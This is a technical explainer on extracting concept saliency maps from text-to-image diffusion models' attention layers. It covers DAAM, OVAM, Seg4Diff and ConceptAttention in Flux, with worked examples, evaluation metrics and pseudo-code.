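# Locating concepts in generated images with a text-to-image model's own attention projections

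## How a text-to-image model uses attention

A text-to-image model is a neural network that turns a written description, the prompt, into a picture. Some of its layers, called attention layers, relate the words of the prompt to regions of the image. Researchers reuse those layers to draw saliency maps, which score each part of an image for one concept, such as "cat" or "sky". Ideally, the scores are high where the concept appears and low elsewhere. This takes no further training because the model already contains the necessary matrices. But researchers must choose which of the model's many internal vectors to read and what to compare them with, and those choices depend on how the model computes.

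### From noise to a picture

Most text-to-image models are diffusion models. Their developers add random noise to real pictures and train a network to predict the noise. To make a new picture, the network starts from pure noise and removes it a little at a time.

Denoising an image's pixels directly takes a lot of computation. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, therefore used an autoencoder. One half compresses an image into a smaller grid of numbers, and the other half expands the grid back into pixels. All the denoising happens on the smaller grid. The Stable Diffusion models work this way.

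For Stable Diffusion 3, Esser, Kulal and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis*, joined image and noise by a straight line. If x₀ is the compressed image and ε is noise, the network's input at noise level t is

z_t = (1 − t)x₀ + tε

so t = 0 is the finished image and t = 1 is noise alone. The network predicts the direction of travel along the line, and each step of generation moves the image some way towards t = 0. The noise level also goes by the name of timestep.

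Flux, a family of models that the company Black Forest Labs first released in August 2024, uses the same training scheme. The company published little about the design at the time, so Greenberg (2025) reconstructed it from the code in *Demystifying Flux Architecture*. The autoencoder shrinks the image's height and width by a factor of 8, and the model then groups the resulting cells into 2×2 blocks. Each block is an image patch covering 16×16 pixels of the final picture, so a 1024×1024 image has 64×64 = 4,096 patches. Each cell holds 16 numbers, according to Black Forest Labs' own later account, *FLUX.1 Kontext* (Batifol, Diagne and colleagues, 2025). A patch therefore starts as 64 numbers, which a linear layer widens to a vector of 3,072. A map with one score per patch can't show detail smaller than a patch, so a whisker two pixels wide gets the same score as the background in its patch.

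The prompt enters Flux by two routes. T5, a language model that stays unchanged while Flux trains, turns the prompt into a sequence of up to 512 vectors called prompt tokens, one for each word or word piece. A second encoder, CLIP, condenses the prompt into a single vector. Flux combines this vector with the noise level and uses the result to rescale and shift the prompt-token and patch vectors at every layer. Every patch therefore receives some information about the prompt without word-to-patch attention.

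### Queries, keys and values

The model now holds one set of vectors for patches and another for words, and attention moves information among them. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, gave the operation its standard form, originally for machine translation. An attention layer contains learned matrices, the query, key and value projections, which turn each incoming vector into three new ones. The match between one vector's query and another's key determines how much the first receives from the second. What it receives is the second one's value. With the queries as the rows of a matrix Q, and the keys and values as the rows of K and V, the whole operation is

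softmax(QKᵀ / √d)V

The product QKᵀ contains the dot product of every query with every key, which is the sum of the products of their matching entries. The number of entries in a query is d. Softmax exponentiates each score and divides the result by the sum of the exponentials in its row, so the weights in a row are positive and add up to 1. Vaswani and colleagues point out that if the entries of a query and a key behave like independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d. They suspected that when d is large, large scores push softmax into a region where the training signal nearly vanishes, so they divided the scores by √d.

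Take an image of two patches, one of fur and one of blue sky, and a prompt of two words, "cat" and "sky", with d = 2. Let the fur patch have the query (2, 0) and the blue patch (0, 1). Let "cat" have the key (2, 0) and the value (1, 3), and "sky" the key (0, 2) and the value (4, 0). The patches then query the words:

| Patch | Dot products with "cat" and "sky" | Divided by √2 | Weights after softmax | Output vector |
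|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fur | 4 and 0 | 2.83 and 0 | 0.944 and 0.056 | (1.17, 2.83) |
| Blue sky | 0 and 2 | 0 and 1.41 | 0.196 and 0.804 | (3.41, 0.59) |

The last column is the attention output vector, the weighted sum of the values. For the fur patch, it is 0.944 × (1, 3) + 0.056 × (4, 0) = (1.17, 2.83).

Either of the last two columns can supply a saliency map. Placing the weights on "cat", 0.944 and 0.196, at the positions of their patches directly gives a cross-attention map. The output vectors contain more information because they also incorporate the values, but turning one into a score requires a second vector to compare it with.

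### Heads, layers and the residual stream

A real attention layer runs this computation many times in parallel, and each run, called a head, has its own projections. The configuration file of FLUX.1-schnell, the fast version of Flux, lists 24 heads of 128 dimensions each, according to a copy posted on Hugging Face by the user art42me. So √d is about 11.3, and the 24 head outputs for a patch are joined end to end into one vector, again of 3,072 numbers. Another learned matrix, the output projection, then mixes the heads.

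The layer adds this result to the incoming vector. The vector is therefore a running total of its original value and everything that earlier layers have added to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this total the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, a study of small language models. A feed-forward network then processes each vector separately and adds its own result to the stream. The model has dozens of such layers and runs all of them at every step of generation.

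The phrase "the vector of a patch" is therefore ambiguous. At each layer, a patch has a residual stream vector, which accumulates the outputs of all earlier layers. The layer also computes a query, a key, a value and an attention output vector for the patch. Maps made from different kinds of vector can look quite different.

### The U-Net and the multi-modal transformer

Models such as Stable Diffusion 2 and SDXL use a U-Net, a convolutional network that takes the compressed image down to coarser grids and back up. Rombach and colleagues built cross-attention layers into it. The queries come from the image, and the keys and values come from the encoded prompt, as in the table above. Each layer has its own projections, but information passes only from words to patches, so every layer projects the same text encoding. The grid size varies with depth. For example, in *Unsupervised Keypoints from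 Pretrained Diffusion Models*, Hedlin, Sharma and colleagues (2023) collected 16×16 and 32×32 cross-attention maps from Stable Diffusion 1.5.

Esser and colleagues considered a fixed text representation "not ideal" and introduced the multi-modal diffusion transformer. This design has since become the usual choice, and *Restoring Semantic Fidelity for Training-Free High-Resolution Image Generation in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) describes modern generators as having moved to it from the U-Net. Prompt tokens and image patches each have their own query, key and value projections, on the reasoning that text and image vectors are different enough in kind to need separate weights. According to *DifFRACT* (2026), a study of the internal circuits of Flux, the layer first normalises and rescales the two sets of vectors and projects each with its own matrices. It then joins them into one sequence,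 applies attention once to the whole sequence, splits the result back into text and image, and adds each part to its own residual stream. Flux also rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on grid position, as Greenberg describes, but leaves the values unchanged.

Every vector in the joined sequence can attend to every other. *Seg4Diff* (2025), which studies these layers as a source of image segmentations, sorts the attention weights into four blocks: image-to-image, image-to-text, text-to-image and text-to-text. For a Flux image of 4,096 patches with all 512 prompt positions in use, one head computes about 21 million weights. About 79 percent are image-to-image, while image-to-text and text-to-image each make up about 10 percent. A patch's weights sum to 1 over words and patches together, whereas in U-Net cross-attention they sum to 1 over the words alone.

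Words now have queries too, so the two-patch example can be extended. Suppose "cat" has the query (1, 0), the fur patch has the key (1, 0) and the value (0, 2), and the blue patch has the key (0, 1) and the value (2, 0). The dot products of the query of "cat" with the keys of the fur patch, the blue patch, "cat" and "sky" are 1, 0, 2 and 0. Dividing by √2 and applying softmax gives weights of 0.249, 0.123, 0.505 and 0.123, and the weighted sum of the four values is (1.24, 2.01). This sum is the attention output vector for "cat", which a U-Net's cross-attention layers never produce. It has the same length as a patch's output vector and is built from the same values.

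After the output projection, the layer adds this result to the residual stream of "cat", so the next layer receives a vector for "cat" that already contains information from this image. *Rare Text Semantics Were Always There in Your Diffusion Transformer* (2025) identifies this layer-by-layer change in the prompt vectors as a clear difference from U-Net models. The change makes it harder to locate a concept that the prompt did not mention. In a U-Net, one can encode the new word, multiply it by a layer's key matrix and compare the result with the image queries. In a multi-modal transformer, a freshly encoded word does not match the kind of vector the deeper layers normally receive, and adding the word to the prompt changes the picture. *ConceptAttention* (Helbling, Meral and colleagues, 2025) is designed to avoid these problems by adding word vectors that take in information from the image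 without affecting it.

### Dual-stream and single-stream layers

The layers just described are dual-stream layers, in which text and image have separate weights and residual streams and interact only in attention. Flux also has single-stream layers, which treat text and image as one sequence and apply the same projections to both. These layers compute attention and the feed-forward step in parallel from the same input, whereas dual-stream layers compute them one after the other. Greenberg suggests that sharing weights saves parameters but allows somewhat less specialisation, though Black Forest Labs has not documented its reasons for the design.

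Flux has 19 dual-stream layers followed by 38 single-stream layers, according to both its configuration file and *ReFlex* (2025), a paper on image editing. Greenberg also counts 19 dual-stream layers. Helbling and colleagues give 18, which looks like a mistake and matters mainly to someone who copies their layer numbers. (Their equations also omit √d.) After the last single-stream layer, the model discards the text vectors and decodes the patches. The newer FLUX.2 also has dual-stream layers followed by single-stream layers, according to *Vision-Language Binding in In-Context Image Generation* (2026).

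ConceptAttention works in the dual-stream layers, which have separate text projections that it can use for new words. *SHIFT* (2026), which alters Flux's internal vectors to steer its output, also intervenes mostly in these layers, because the two streams are still explicitly separate there.

### Scoring patches, and scoring the scores

The task is to score each patch of an image by how strongly a given word applies there. The image may be one that the model is generating, or a photograph that has been compressed and partly noised so that the model can process it. Testing the resulting map of scores requires a human-drawn outline of the object and a rule for deciding from each patch's score whether it counts as part of the object. When testing for a single object, Helbling and colleagues mark every patch that scores above the map's mean.

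Pixel accuracy is the share of all positions, background included, that the map labels correctly. Suppose the map marks 40 patches as "cat", the cat occupies 50, and 30 patches are in both sets. The map then misses 20 cat patches and wrongly marks 10 others. On a grid of 100 patches, these 30 mistakes give an accuracy of 70 percent. On Flux's grid of 4,096 patches, they give 99.3 percent because there is more correctly labeled background, although the cat is outlined no better.

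Intersection over union (IoU) removes this effect for the object itself. It divides the number of shared patches by the number in either set, which gives 30 / (40 + 50 − 30) = 0.5 whatever the size of the grid. *A Survey on Deep Learning-based Architectures for Semantic Segmentation on 2D images* (2019) describes it as more informative than pixel accuracy because it counts false alarms. Mean intersection over union, or mIoU, averages the ratio over classes, following the formula in *Fully Convolutional Networks for Semantic Segmentation* (2016), so the result depends on which classes are included. *[Re] Improving Interpretation Faithfulness for Vision Transformers* (2025), for instance, averages over two classes, foreground and background. On the large grid the background's IoU is 0.993, so the two-class mIoU is about 0.75 even though the IoU for the cat is still 0.5.

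Both measures depend on the cut-off score above which a patch is marked as cat, but mean average precision does not. To compute it, one ranks the patches by score and lowers the cut-off step by step, recording at each step the precision (the share of marked patches that are truly cat) and the recall (the share of cat patches found so far). Average precision is the area under the resulting curve, and mean average precision is its average over classes or test images. If the five top-ranked patches are cat, cat, other, cat, other, and the image has three cat patches, the precision at each cat patch is 1, 1 and 0.75, which averages to 0.92. A map that ranks every cat patch above every non-cat patch has an average precision of 1, even if a cut-off at the mean score would mark half the background as cat.

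## Reading the attention between prompt words and image patches

The quickest way to map a word to regions of an image is to save attention weights that the model already computes. In a U-Net, a single image yields thousands of cross-attention maps for each word, one for each combination of head, layer and generation step. The maps differ in size and content, so researchers have to decide which to use and how to combine them.

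### DAAM: adding up every map

*What the DAAM* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2022) used all of them to find which parts of an image each word of the prompt influences most. The standard techniques were impractical. Computing gradients would have taken a backward pass through the network for every pixel at every step, and perturbing the input didn't work well because even small changes gave very different images. The model already computes attention weights as it generates an image, and earlier work on image editing had suggested that these weights follow the layout of the picture.

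Their method, DAAM (short for diffusion attentive attribution maps), records the weights after softmax from every head of every cross-attention layer, at every step. It enlarges each map to the size of the image by bicubic interpolation, which estimates the missing values smoothly from their neighbours, and then adds the enlarged maps together. If F is the enlarged map of word k from layer i, head h and step t, the total at position (x, y) is

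D_k(x, y) = Σ_i Σ_h Σ_t F_{k,i,h,t}(x, y)

These totals can serve as a heat map. To get a yes-or-no mask, DAAM marks every position whose total is at least a fraction τ of the highest total in the map. If the highest total is 200 and τ is 0.4, it marks every position with a total of 80 or more. Because the cut-off depends on the highest total in each map, everything in the prompt gets a mask, including commas and the names of things that aren't in the picture.

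Tang and colleagues tested these masks on images that Stable Diffusion 2.0 generated in 30 steps each. They took 100 prompts from COCO, a large collection of captioned photographs, and made another 100 by swapping nouns at random, to get scenes unlikely to be in the training data. Two annotators outlined the objects that the prompts named. The table gives the mean IoU in percent, with τ = 0.4 for DAAM. "COCO classes" are the 80 kinds of object that COCO labels.

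| Method | COCO prompts, COCO classes | COCO prompts, all nouns | Swapped nouns, COCO classes | Swapped nouns, all nouns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marking the whole image | 20.4 | 21.1 | 19.5 | 19.3 |
| STEGO | 35.8 | 53.6 | 42.9 | 54.5 |
| DAAM | 64.8 | 60.7 | 60.8 | 58.3 |
| CLIPSeg | 78.6 | 71.6 | 74.6 | 70.9 |
| Mask2Former | 84.0 | 32.5 | 80.0 | 36.7 |

Mask2Former, which was trained on outlines of COCO's 80 classes, beat DAAM by about 19 points on those classes but did badly on other nouns. CLIPSeg, which was trained on outlines paired with phrases, beat DAAM in every column. DAAM beat STEGO, which is trained without outlines, partly because DAAM had the objects' names from the prompt, an advantage that Tang and colleagues acknowledge. Changing τ to 0.3 or 0.5 lowered DAAM's score by at most 6 points.

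Many words are hard to outline in an image. In a picture of people running, for instance, it is unclear whether the arms count as "running". Tang and colleagues therefore also asked crowdworkers to rate how well heat maps reflected their words, from "bad" to "excellent", with three raters for each of 2,800 pairs of word and prompt. They removed pairs that any rater found too abstract. Maps for nouns, verbs and adjectives scored around "good", and maps for numerals and adverbs were closer to "fair". These ratings are weaker evidence than the outlines. They show only that the maps look plausible, since, as Tang and colleagues concede, the same highlighted legs could pass for "running" or for "quickly".

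The maps of different words also overlap. Across images from 1,000 captions, the masks of two unrelated words had a mean IoU of 47.5 percent. Maps for adjectives spread especially widely. In "a rusty shovel sitting in a clean shed", the map for "rusty" extended far beyond the shovel. When Tang and colleagues held the layout fixed and replaced "rusty" with "metallic" or "wooden", the shed turned grey or wooden as well, so in this case at least, the broad map matched the adjective's broad effect on the picture.

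Overlap between two objects' masks can also be a sign that the model failed to draw both. When prompted for two things of the same kind, such as "a giraffe and a zebra", the model drew both in 52 percent of images, compared with 61 percent for unlike pairs. The masks overlapped about twice as much for pairs of the same kind (46.7 percent compared with 22.9 percent). Where the overlap reached 60 percent, at most 36 percent of the images contained both objects.

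Adding up attention across steps removes any record of when a word's attention settled on a region. *Attention Dynamics in Diffusion Models* (2026) describes a tool that keeps the steps separate, so a user can see how two words compete for the same area as the image forms.

### OVAM: querying other words, and better vectors than words

DAAM can only map words from the prompt. In a U-Net this restriction is easy to lift, because the keys depend only on the text. In *Open-Vocabulary Attention Maps with Token Optimization for Semantic Segmentation in Diffusion Models*, Marcos-Manchón, Alcover-Couso and colleagues (2024) generate an image from one prompt and save the patches' queries. They then encode a second text, the attribution prompt, and multiply the encoding by each layer's key matrix. The saved queries and the new keys give new attention weights, which they add up as in DAAM. With this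 method, OVAM, they could make an image from "monkey with hat walking" and then map "mouth". If the two texts are identical, OVAM gives the same totals as DAAM.

The softmax runs over the tokens of the attribution prompt, so a word's map depends on the other tokens in that prompt. A token on its own would get a weight of 1 at every patch. Marcos-Manchón and colleagues used "A photograph of a" followed by the object's name.

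OVAM widens the vocabulary that can be mapped, but its maps are no more accurate than DAAM's before post-processing. Both scored a mean IoU of 66.2 percent on images from simple prompts. OVAM reached 70.4 percent only after two refinements, one that used the attention among patches and one that fitted the mask to edges in the image.

A larger gain came from token optimisation, which replaces the word's vector with a better one. Marcos-Manchón and colleagues started with two vectors, one for the name of the object and one for the marker that opens every text, which tends to capture the background in Stable Diffusion. They computed a map for each, compared both maps with a human-drawn outline, and adjusted the two vectors by gradient descent to reduce the mismatch. The model's weights stayed fixed. One annotated image per class was enough, and the optimisation took less than a minute on a single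 GPU. The resulting vectors work on new images and also improved other methods that read the same cross-attention layers.

Token optimisation raised OVAM's mean IoU from 70.4 to 82.5 percent on simple prompts and from 58.2 to 69.2 percent on COCO captions. Among the listed classes, "person" changed the most, rising from 19.7 to 60.9 percent. The patch queries evidently distinguished people from their surroundings much better than the map for the word "person" suggested, so a poor map may mean only that the inspector chose a poor word. However, an optimised vector doesn't correspond to any word, so its map is less informative about how a word in the prompt affected the picture. Optimisation also requires an outline, which removes part of the appeal of a training-free method.

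Marcos-Manchón and colleagues also qualify Tang and colleagues' conclusion in DAAM that every layer and every step improves the masks. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, the 16×16 maps alone scored 71.5 percent on simple prompts, slightly better than all three grid sizes together, while the 32×32 maps alone scored 30.5 percent. Using all the steps still gave the best results.

### The same weights in a multi-modal transformer

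Two of the four blocks of attention weights in a multi-modal transformer relate words to patches, so each word has two possible maps. Image-to-text weights use patch queries and word keys, while text-to-image weights use word queries and patch keys.

The earlier example with a fur patch and a blue patch shows the difference. The fur patch's query has dot products of 2, 0, 4 and 0 with the keys of the fur patch, the blue patch, "cat" and "sky". After division by √2 and softmax, its weight on "cat" is 0.735. The same calculation gives the blue patch a weight of 0.123 on "cat". In the other direction, the weights from "cat" to the fur and blue patches were 0.249 and 0.123. The fur patch's value is therefore about six times the blue patch's in the first map and about twice the blue patch's in the second.

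*Seg4Diff* found a similar difference in real images. Its image-to-text maps covered whole objects, while its text-to-image maps tended to be faint or partial. The suggested reason is that image-to-text attention directly updates the patches, which become the picture, whereas text-to-image attention updates only the words. The evidence is a set of example maps, which *Seg4Diff* does not present as proof. Still, the direction matters when comparing methods. Helbling and colleagues compare ConceptAttention with raw cross-attention maps that they define in the text-to-image direction, which may be the weaker of the two.

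To segment a photograph, *Seg4Diff* adds noise to it and prompts the model with the names of the objects it contains, for example "car mountain sky water". It takes the image-to-text weights from a single layer, averages them over the heads, and assigns each pixel to the name with the highest weight. The names come from the human labels, so the method has to locate the objects but not determine which ones are present.

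The choice of layer makes a large difference. *Seg4Diff* ran Stable Diffusion 3 without its T5 text encoder to save memory, and found that the middle layers gave the best segmentations, with layer 9 the best of all. In most layers, the queries and keys of the patches grouped largely by position, but in layer 9 they grouped by object. The value vectors of the text tokens were also unusually long in layer 9 compared with those of the patches. Their length matters because a patch receives each value multiplied by its attention weight, so even a high weight on a very short value adds little.

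*Seg4Diff* tested whether each layer's weights affect the generated image, since a good map in layer 9 could still be a by-product. It blurred the image-to-text weights of one layer at a time along the sequence of words, so that each patch's weight on one word spread to the neighbouring words while its total stayed the same, and then regenerated the image. Blurring layer 9 produced images that no longer matched the prompt, while blurring other layers caused mostly minor damage and largely preserved the content. This is better evidence than a segmentation score that the weights in layer 9 help to put the prompt's content into the image, although it doesn't show that every detail of a map matters.

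The best layer varies between models. It was again layer 9 in Stable Diffusion 3.5, but in Flux, layers 12 and 17 showed the same pattern. *AnchorDiff* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) found that even maps from the best layers spill from the queried object onto others that look like it.

*Seg4Diff* also tested a prompt made up entirely of padding, the filler tokens that bring a short prompt up to a fixed length. Individual padding tokens still attended to coherent regions, and different tokens picked out different objects or parts. A clean outline in a token's attention map is therefore not enough to show that the token's meaning caused the object to appear there.

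The main practical limit is that only words in the prompt can be queried. *Seg4Diff* could put any class names in the prompt because the photograph already existed. During generation, an added word would change the picture, and OVAM's solution does not work here because a freshly encoded word does not suit the deeper layers. One could finish the image, add noise to it again and run the model with a longer prompt, but the attention weights would then describe this second run rather than the one that made the picture.

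### What averages hide

Some methods average the maps of all the prompt's tokens as a general guide to where the objects are. *MMDiff* (Akarken, Kupyn and Rupprecht, 2026), which extracts segmentations and depth maps from Flux, argues that articles, prepositions and punctuation make such averages less precise. This agrees with Tang and colleagues' observation that articles and punctuation seem to attend broadly across the image.

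Softmax contributes to the problem by making each patch's weights add up to 1, even if no word is relevant to the patch. *SACE* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that much of the surplus weight falls on function words and the end-of-text marker. Mapping a single word avoids mixing in these tokens' broad maps, but the word's weights still depend on how much the other tokens absorb. A word may therefore have a weight of 0.1 in one prompt and 0.2 in another even if both pictures show the concept equally strongly.

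Averaging over heads can hide even more. *SACE* is about removing unwanted concepts from Infinity-8B, which builds an image by predicting a series of ever finer grids, starting from a single cell, rather than by diffusion. Yang and colleagues averaged the weight on the word "nude" in a 12-token prompt over all 1,120 of the model's attention heads. On the first grid the average was only about 0.045, although they report weights as high as 0.8 in specialised heads. An even split would have given each token 0.083, so the word would seem to receive little attention if we looked only at the average. At most 63 heads could have had a weight of 0.8, because more would have raised the average above 0.045. These figures come from one prompt, and a one-cell grid has no layout, so they show how averaging dilutes a strong response but not how it affects a map.

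In *Selective Aggregation of Attention Maps Improves Diffusion-Based Visual Interpretation*, Park, Ko and colleagues (2026) tested how selecting heads affects the maps in Stable Diffusion 1.4, which has 128 cross-attention heads. To find the heads most relevant to animals, they generated random images and recorded which of 34 sample words, each representing a concept, received the most attention from each head. They based a head's relevance to animals on how often the animal word ranked first. They then generated 100 images of animals and averaged the maps of the 30 most relevant heads. With a cut-off of 0.4, the mean IoU was 77.7 percent, compared with 75.4 percent for DAAM's average over all heads and 61.7 percent for the 30 least relevant heads.

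The gain over DAAM is small and depends on the number of heads. At the same cut-off, 20 heads scored 70.0 percent and 40 heads scored 74.1 percent, both worse than using all 128. Park and colleagues also chose 30 heads using the benchmark they used for the comparison, which favours their method. The 16-point gap between the most and least relevant heads is much more convincing evidence that heads specialise.

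Using too few heads might plausibly do worse, because averaging across heads can complete an object's outline as well as blur it. In layer 9 of Stable Diffusion 3, *Seg4Diff* found that individual heads covered different parts of an object, such as the ears or the legs of a bear, and that their average covered the whole animal.

Selecting heads is more clearly useful when a word has two meanings. Given the prompt "A mouse and other office objects are on the desk", the model generated both a rodent and a computer mouse, and DAAM's map for "mouse" highlighted both. When Park and colleagues averaged only the heads most relevant to animals, the map highlighted only the rodent. With the heads most relevant to electronics, it highlighted only the computer mouse.

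## Adding concept tokens that read the image without changing it

OVAM's way of querying new words does not work in multi-modal transformers, where a new word needs a vector that changes from layer to layer as the prompt tokens do. ConceptAttention produces such vectors by running a third set of tokens, the concept tokens, through the dual-stream layers alongside the image patches and prompt tokens. At each layer, the concept tokens take in information from the patches but pass none to the patches or prompt tokens. For an image generated from the prompt "A hot air balloon over a lake", Helbling and colleagues mapped "balloon", "sun", "sky", "mountain", "clouds" and "water", of which only "balloon" is in the prompt.

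### From a word to a concept token

The inspector lists the concepts, each of which must be a single token for T5, the language model that encodes Flux's prompts. T5 turns each concept into a vector, c⁰, which enters the first layer the same way a prompt token does.

T5 is a transformer, so the vector it gives a word depends on the other words in the same text. In a prompt about a desk, the vector for "mouse" may already represent the computer device more than the animal. Encoding the concepts one at a time makes them start out independent of one another. A word encoded alone gets T5's default mixture of meanings, and only information from the image can then determine which one applies.

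The one-token limit restricts which concepts the inspector can look for. Helbling and colleagues ran most of their tests on ImageNet-Segmentation, a set of 4,276 photographs in 445 categories, and shortened the category names to fit, so "Maltese dog" became "dog". Their scores therefore measure how well the method finds a dog, but not whether it could tell a Maltese from another breed. The formulas allow an inspector to enter two tokens for a two-word name, but this would give two maps and require a rule for combining them.

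### One-way attention

At each dual-stream layer, ConceptAttention normalises the concept tokens c and multiplies them by the query, key and value projections that the layer uses for the prompt, Q_p, K_p and V_p:

q_c = Q_p c, k_c = K_p c, v_c = V_p c

It then runs an extra attention operation. The queries come from the concept tokens alone, and the keys and values come from the patches and the concept tokens together. If k_xc and v_xc are the keys and values of the patches followed by those of the concepts, the attention output vectors of the concept tokens are

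o_c = softmax(q_c k_xcᵀ / √d) v_xc

Meanwhile, the patches and prompt tokens go through the model's original operation, where the subscript xp stands for patches and prompt tokens together:

o_x, o_p = softmax(q_xp k_xpᵀ / √d) v_xp

The table shows which vectors attend to which.

| Queries from | Keys and values of patches | Keys and values of prompt tokens | Keys and values of concept tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
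| Patches | Yes | Yes | No |
| Prompt tokens | Yes | Yes | No |
| Concept tokens | Yes | No | Yes |

The names of these directions can be confusing. Helbling and colleagues put the source of the information first, so they use "image to concept" for the arrangement that *Seg4Diff* would call "text-to-image".

In the example with a fur patch and a blue patch, suppose the concept tokens "cat" and "sky" have the same queries, keys and values as the prompt tokens. The query of "sky", which was not given earlier, is (0, 1). Its dot products with the keys of the fur patch, the blue patch, "cat" and "sky" are 0, 1, 0 and 2. After division by √2 and softmax, the weights are 0.123, 0.249, 0.123 and 0.505, and the output vector is (2.64, 0.61). The output vector for "cat" is (1.24, 2.01), the same as for the prompt token "cat", because the prompt contained the same two words.

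In a real model, the concept token and the prompt token would differ because the prompt token attends to the rest of the prompt, including any padding, while the concept token attends only to the image patches and the other concepts on the list.

Information from the prompt still reaches the concept tokens indirectly. The patches have attended to the prompt in every earlier layer, and the concept tokens attend to the patches. A map for "sun" therefore comes from patch vectors that already contain some information about "hot air balloon" and "lake".

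### Why the picture stays the same

The formula for o_x and o_p does not include q_c, k_c or v_c. If the patches and prompt tokens entering a layer are the same with and without concept tokens, their attention outputs are the same too. The rest of the layer processes each vector separately, with settings that depend only on the noise level and CLIP's summary of the prompt. The patches and prompt tokens that leave the layer and enter the next are therefore the same as well.

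With the same prompt and starting noise, the image patches and prompt tokens entering the first layer are the same whether or not concept tokens are added. They stay the same through all the dual-stream layers. The single-stream layers receive only patches and prompt tokens, so the network's prediction doesn't change, and neither does the slightly less noisy image it passes to the next step. This holds at every step, so the final image is the one the model would have generated without the concept tokens.

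For this to work, the patches' softmax must exclude the concept tokens. Setting their values to zero would not be enough. In the running example, the fur patch puts a weight of 0.735 on "cat". Suppose a fifth token, "hat", has a dot product of 2 with the fur patch's query and a value of (0, 0). It adds nothing directly to the weighted sum, but it takes a share of the total weight, so the weight on "cat" drops to 0.623. This changes the fur patch's output vector, which would change the picture.

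Anyone who writes their own version can test it by running the same prompt and starting noise with and without concept tokens. The two images should match, apart from possible rounding differences if the program groups the calculations differently. A visible difference means the concept tokens are influencing the image.

### Keeping up with the layers

An output vector is enough to compare a concept with the patches at one layer. To continue to the next layer, the concept token needs the same update that a prompt token would get. In the notation of Helbling and colleagues, this takes two steps:

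c ← c + α₁ P o_c

c ← c + α₂ MLP((1 + γ) norm(c) + β)

In the first step, the output projection P combines the attention heads' outputs, and the layer adds the result to the concept's residual stream. In the second, the layer normalises the sum, rescales it by 1 + γ, shifts it by β, passes it through the feed-forward network (MLP) and adds the output to the stream. The gates α₁ and α₂ control how much each step contributes. The model computes γ, β and the gates from the noise level and the CLIP vector. The layer uses the same weights for the concept as for the prompt.

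The update matters because the projections of layer 10, for example, were trained on text vectors that nine earlier layers had already changed. In ConceptAttention, a concept token reaching layer 10 has been through nine updates of the same form as the prompt's. It still differs somewhat from a prompt token because it has never attended to the prompt, but it should be much closer to one than a fresh encoding is.

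In code, one dual-stream layer with concept tokens looks like this, where `attend(q, k, v)` stands for softmax(qkᵀ / √d)v:

```
def layer(x, p, c):                  # patches, prompt tokens, concepts
    qx, kx, vx = image_projections(x)
    qp, kp, vp = text_projections(p)
    qc, kc, vc = text_projections(c)         # the prompt's weights again

    # the model's own attention, unchanged
    ox, op = split(attend(join(qx, qp), join(kx, kp), join(vx, vp)))

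    # the added one-way attention
    oc = attend(qc, join(kx, kc), join(vx, vc))

    x_next = image_update(x, ox)
    p_next = text_update(p, op)
    c_next = text_update(c, oc)              # the prompt's weights again
    return x_next, p_next, c_next, ox, oc
```

The layer returns `ox` and `oc` because ConceptAttention scores the patches by comparing these two sets of vectors. The program can discard the concept tokens after the last dual-stream layer. At the next generation step they start again from c⁰, just as the prompt tokens start again from their T5 vectors, so each step's concept tokens describe the image at that step's noise level.

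### Position, scale and other details

The published equations simplify what Flux computes, so anyone rebuilding the method from them has to fill in several details. Flux modulates (rescales and shifts) the vectors before the query, key and value projections and again before the feed-forward network, but the equations include only the second modulation. Flux also normalises each head's queries and keys before comparing them. Concept tokens need both operations because the text projections and the weights that follow them were trained with both.

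Flux rotates queries and keys by position, so the match between two patches can depend on how far apart they are. Prompt tokens have no place on the grid, so the first generation of Flux gives them all position zero, where the rotation leaves a vector unchanged. The equations don't mention rotation, but since a concept token uses the prompt's projections, the consistent choice is to give it position zero too and rotate the patches' keys as usual.

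When every concept has position zero, the order of the list makes no difference, because attention itself does not depend on order. "Cat, sky, grass" and "grass, cat, sky" should give the same three maps. If the concepts instead had positions 1, 2 and 3 along one side of the grid, how strongly each one matched the patches would depend partly on its place in the list. Shuffling the list is therefore another quick test of an implementation.

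The pseudo-code in Helbling and colleagues' appendix puts the scaling factor in the wrong place. It applies softmax to the raw dot products and then multiplies the resulting weights by a scale, whereas standard attention divides the dot products by √d before the softmax. *FreeCus* (2025), a paper on generating new images of a given subject, writes Flux's attention in the standard way. *Interpretable Motion-Attentive Maps*, which adds a similar stream of concept tokens to video generators, does the same for its concept tokens.

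The order of the division and the softmax makes a large difference in Flux, where √d is about 11.3. Suppose a concept's dot products with two patches differ by 11.3. If the division comes first, the difference shrinks to 1, and the better-matching patch gets 2.7 times the weight of the other. If the softmax comes first, the better-matching patch gets about 80,000 times the weight, so the concept token in effect copies the value of a single patch. Multiplying by the scale afterwards, assuming it is 1/√d, keeps that ratio and makes the weights add up to 0.09 instead of 1, which shrinks the output vector to about an eleventh of its proper length.

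The misplaced scale is probably a mistake in the write-up. A concept token computed that way would quickly become unlike the prompt tokens the layers were trained on, which would defeat the purpose of reusing the layers' weights. Either way, a new implementation should divide first.

### What the concept tokens need to attend to

Helbling and colleagues ran four versions of the method on ImageNet-Segmentation with FLUX.1-schnell to test how much each part of the one-way attention contributes. They queried the object's name together with a fixed set of background concepts such as "grass" and "sky". The table gives their results in percent.

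| What concept tokens attend to | Pixel accuracy | mIoU | Mean average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 52.63 | 35.72 | 70.21 |
| Concepts only | 51.68 | 34.85 | 69.36 |
| Image only | 76.51 | 61.96 | 86.73 |
| Image and concepts | 83.07 | 71.04 | 90.45 |

Concept tokens that never attend to the image are nearly useless for outlining objects. Their accuracy is close to the 50 percent expected from guessing at random for each pixel. These tokens still pass through the text side of every layer, so processing a word as the model would process a prompt is not enough. Letting them attend to the image adds 26 points of mIoU.

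Attention among the concepts lowers mIoU by about 1 point on its own, but raises it by 9 when the concept tokens also attend to the image. Those 9 points account for most of ConceptAttention's advantage over simpler maps. Raw cross-attention maps from Flux scored 59.90 on the same benchmark, 2 points below the version whose concepts attend only to the image and 11 below the full version.

Helbling and colleagues hypothesize that attention among the concepts lets them "repel from each other", which would avoid redundancy. "Dog" and "grass" would become more distinct by attending to each other, and their maps would overlap less. The ablation doesn't test this hypothesis directly.

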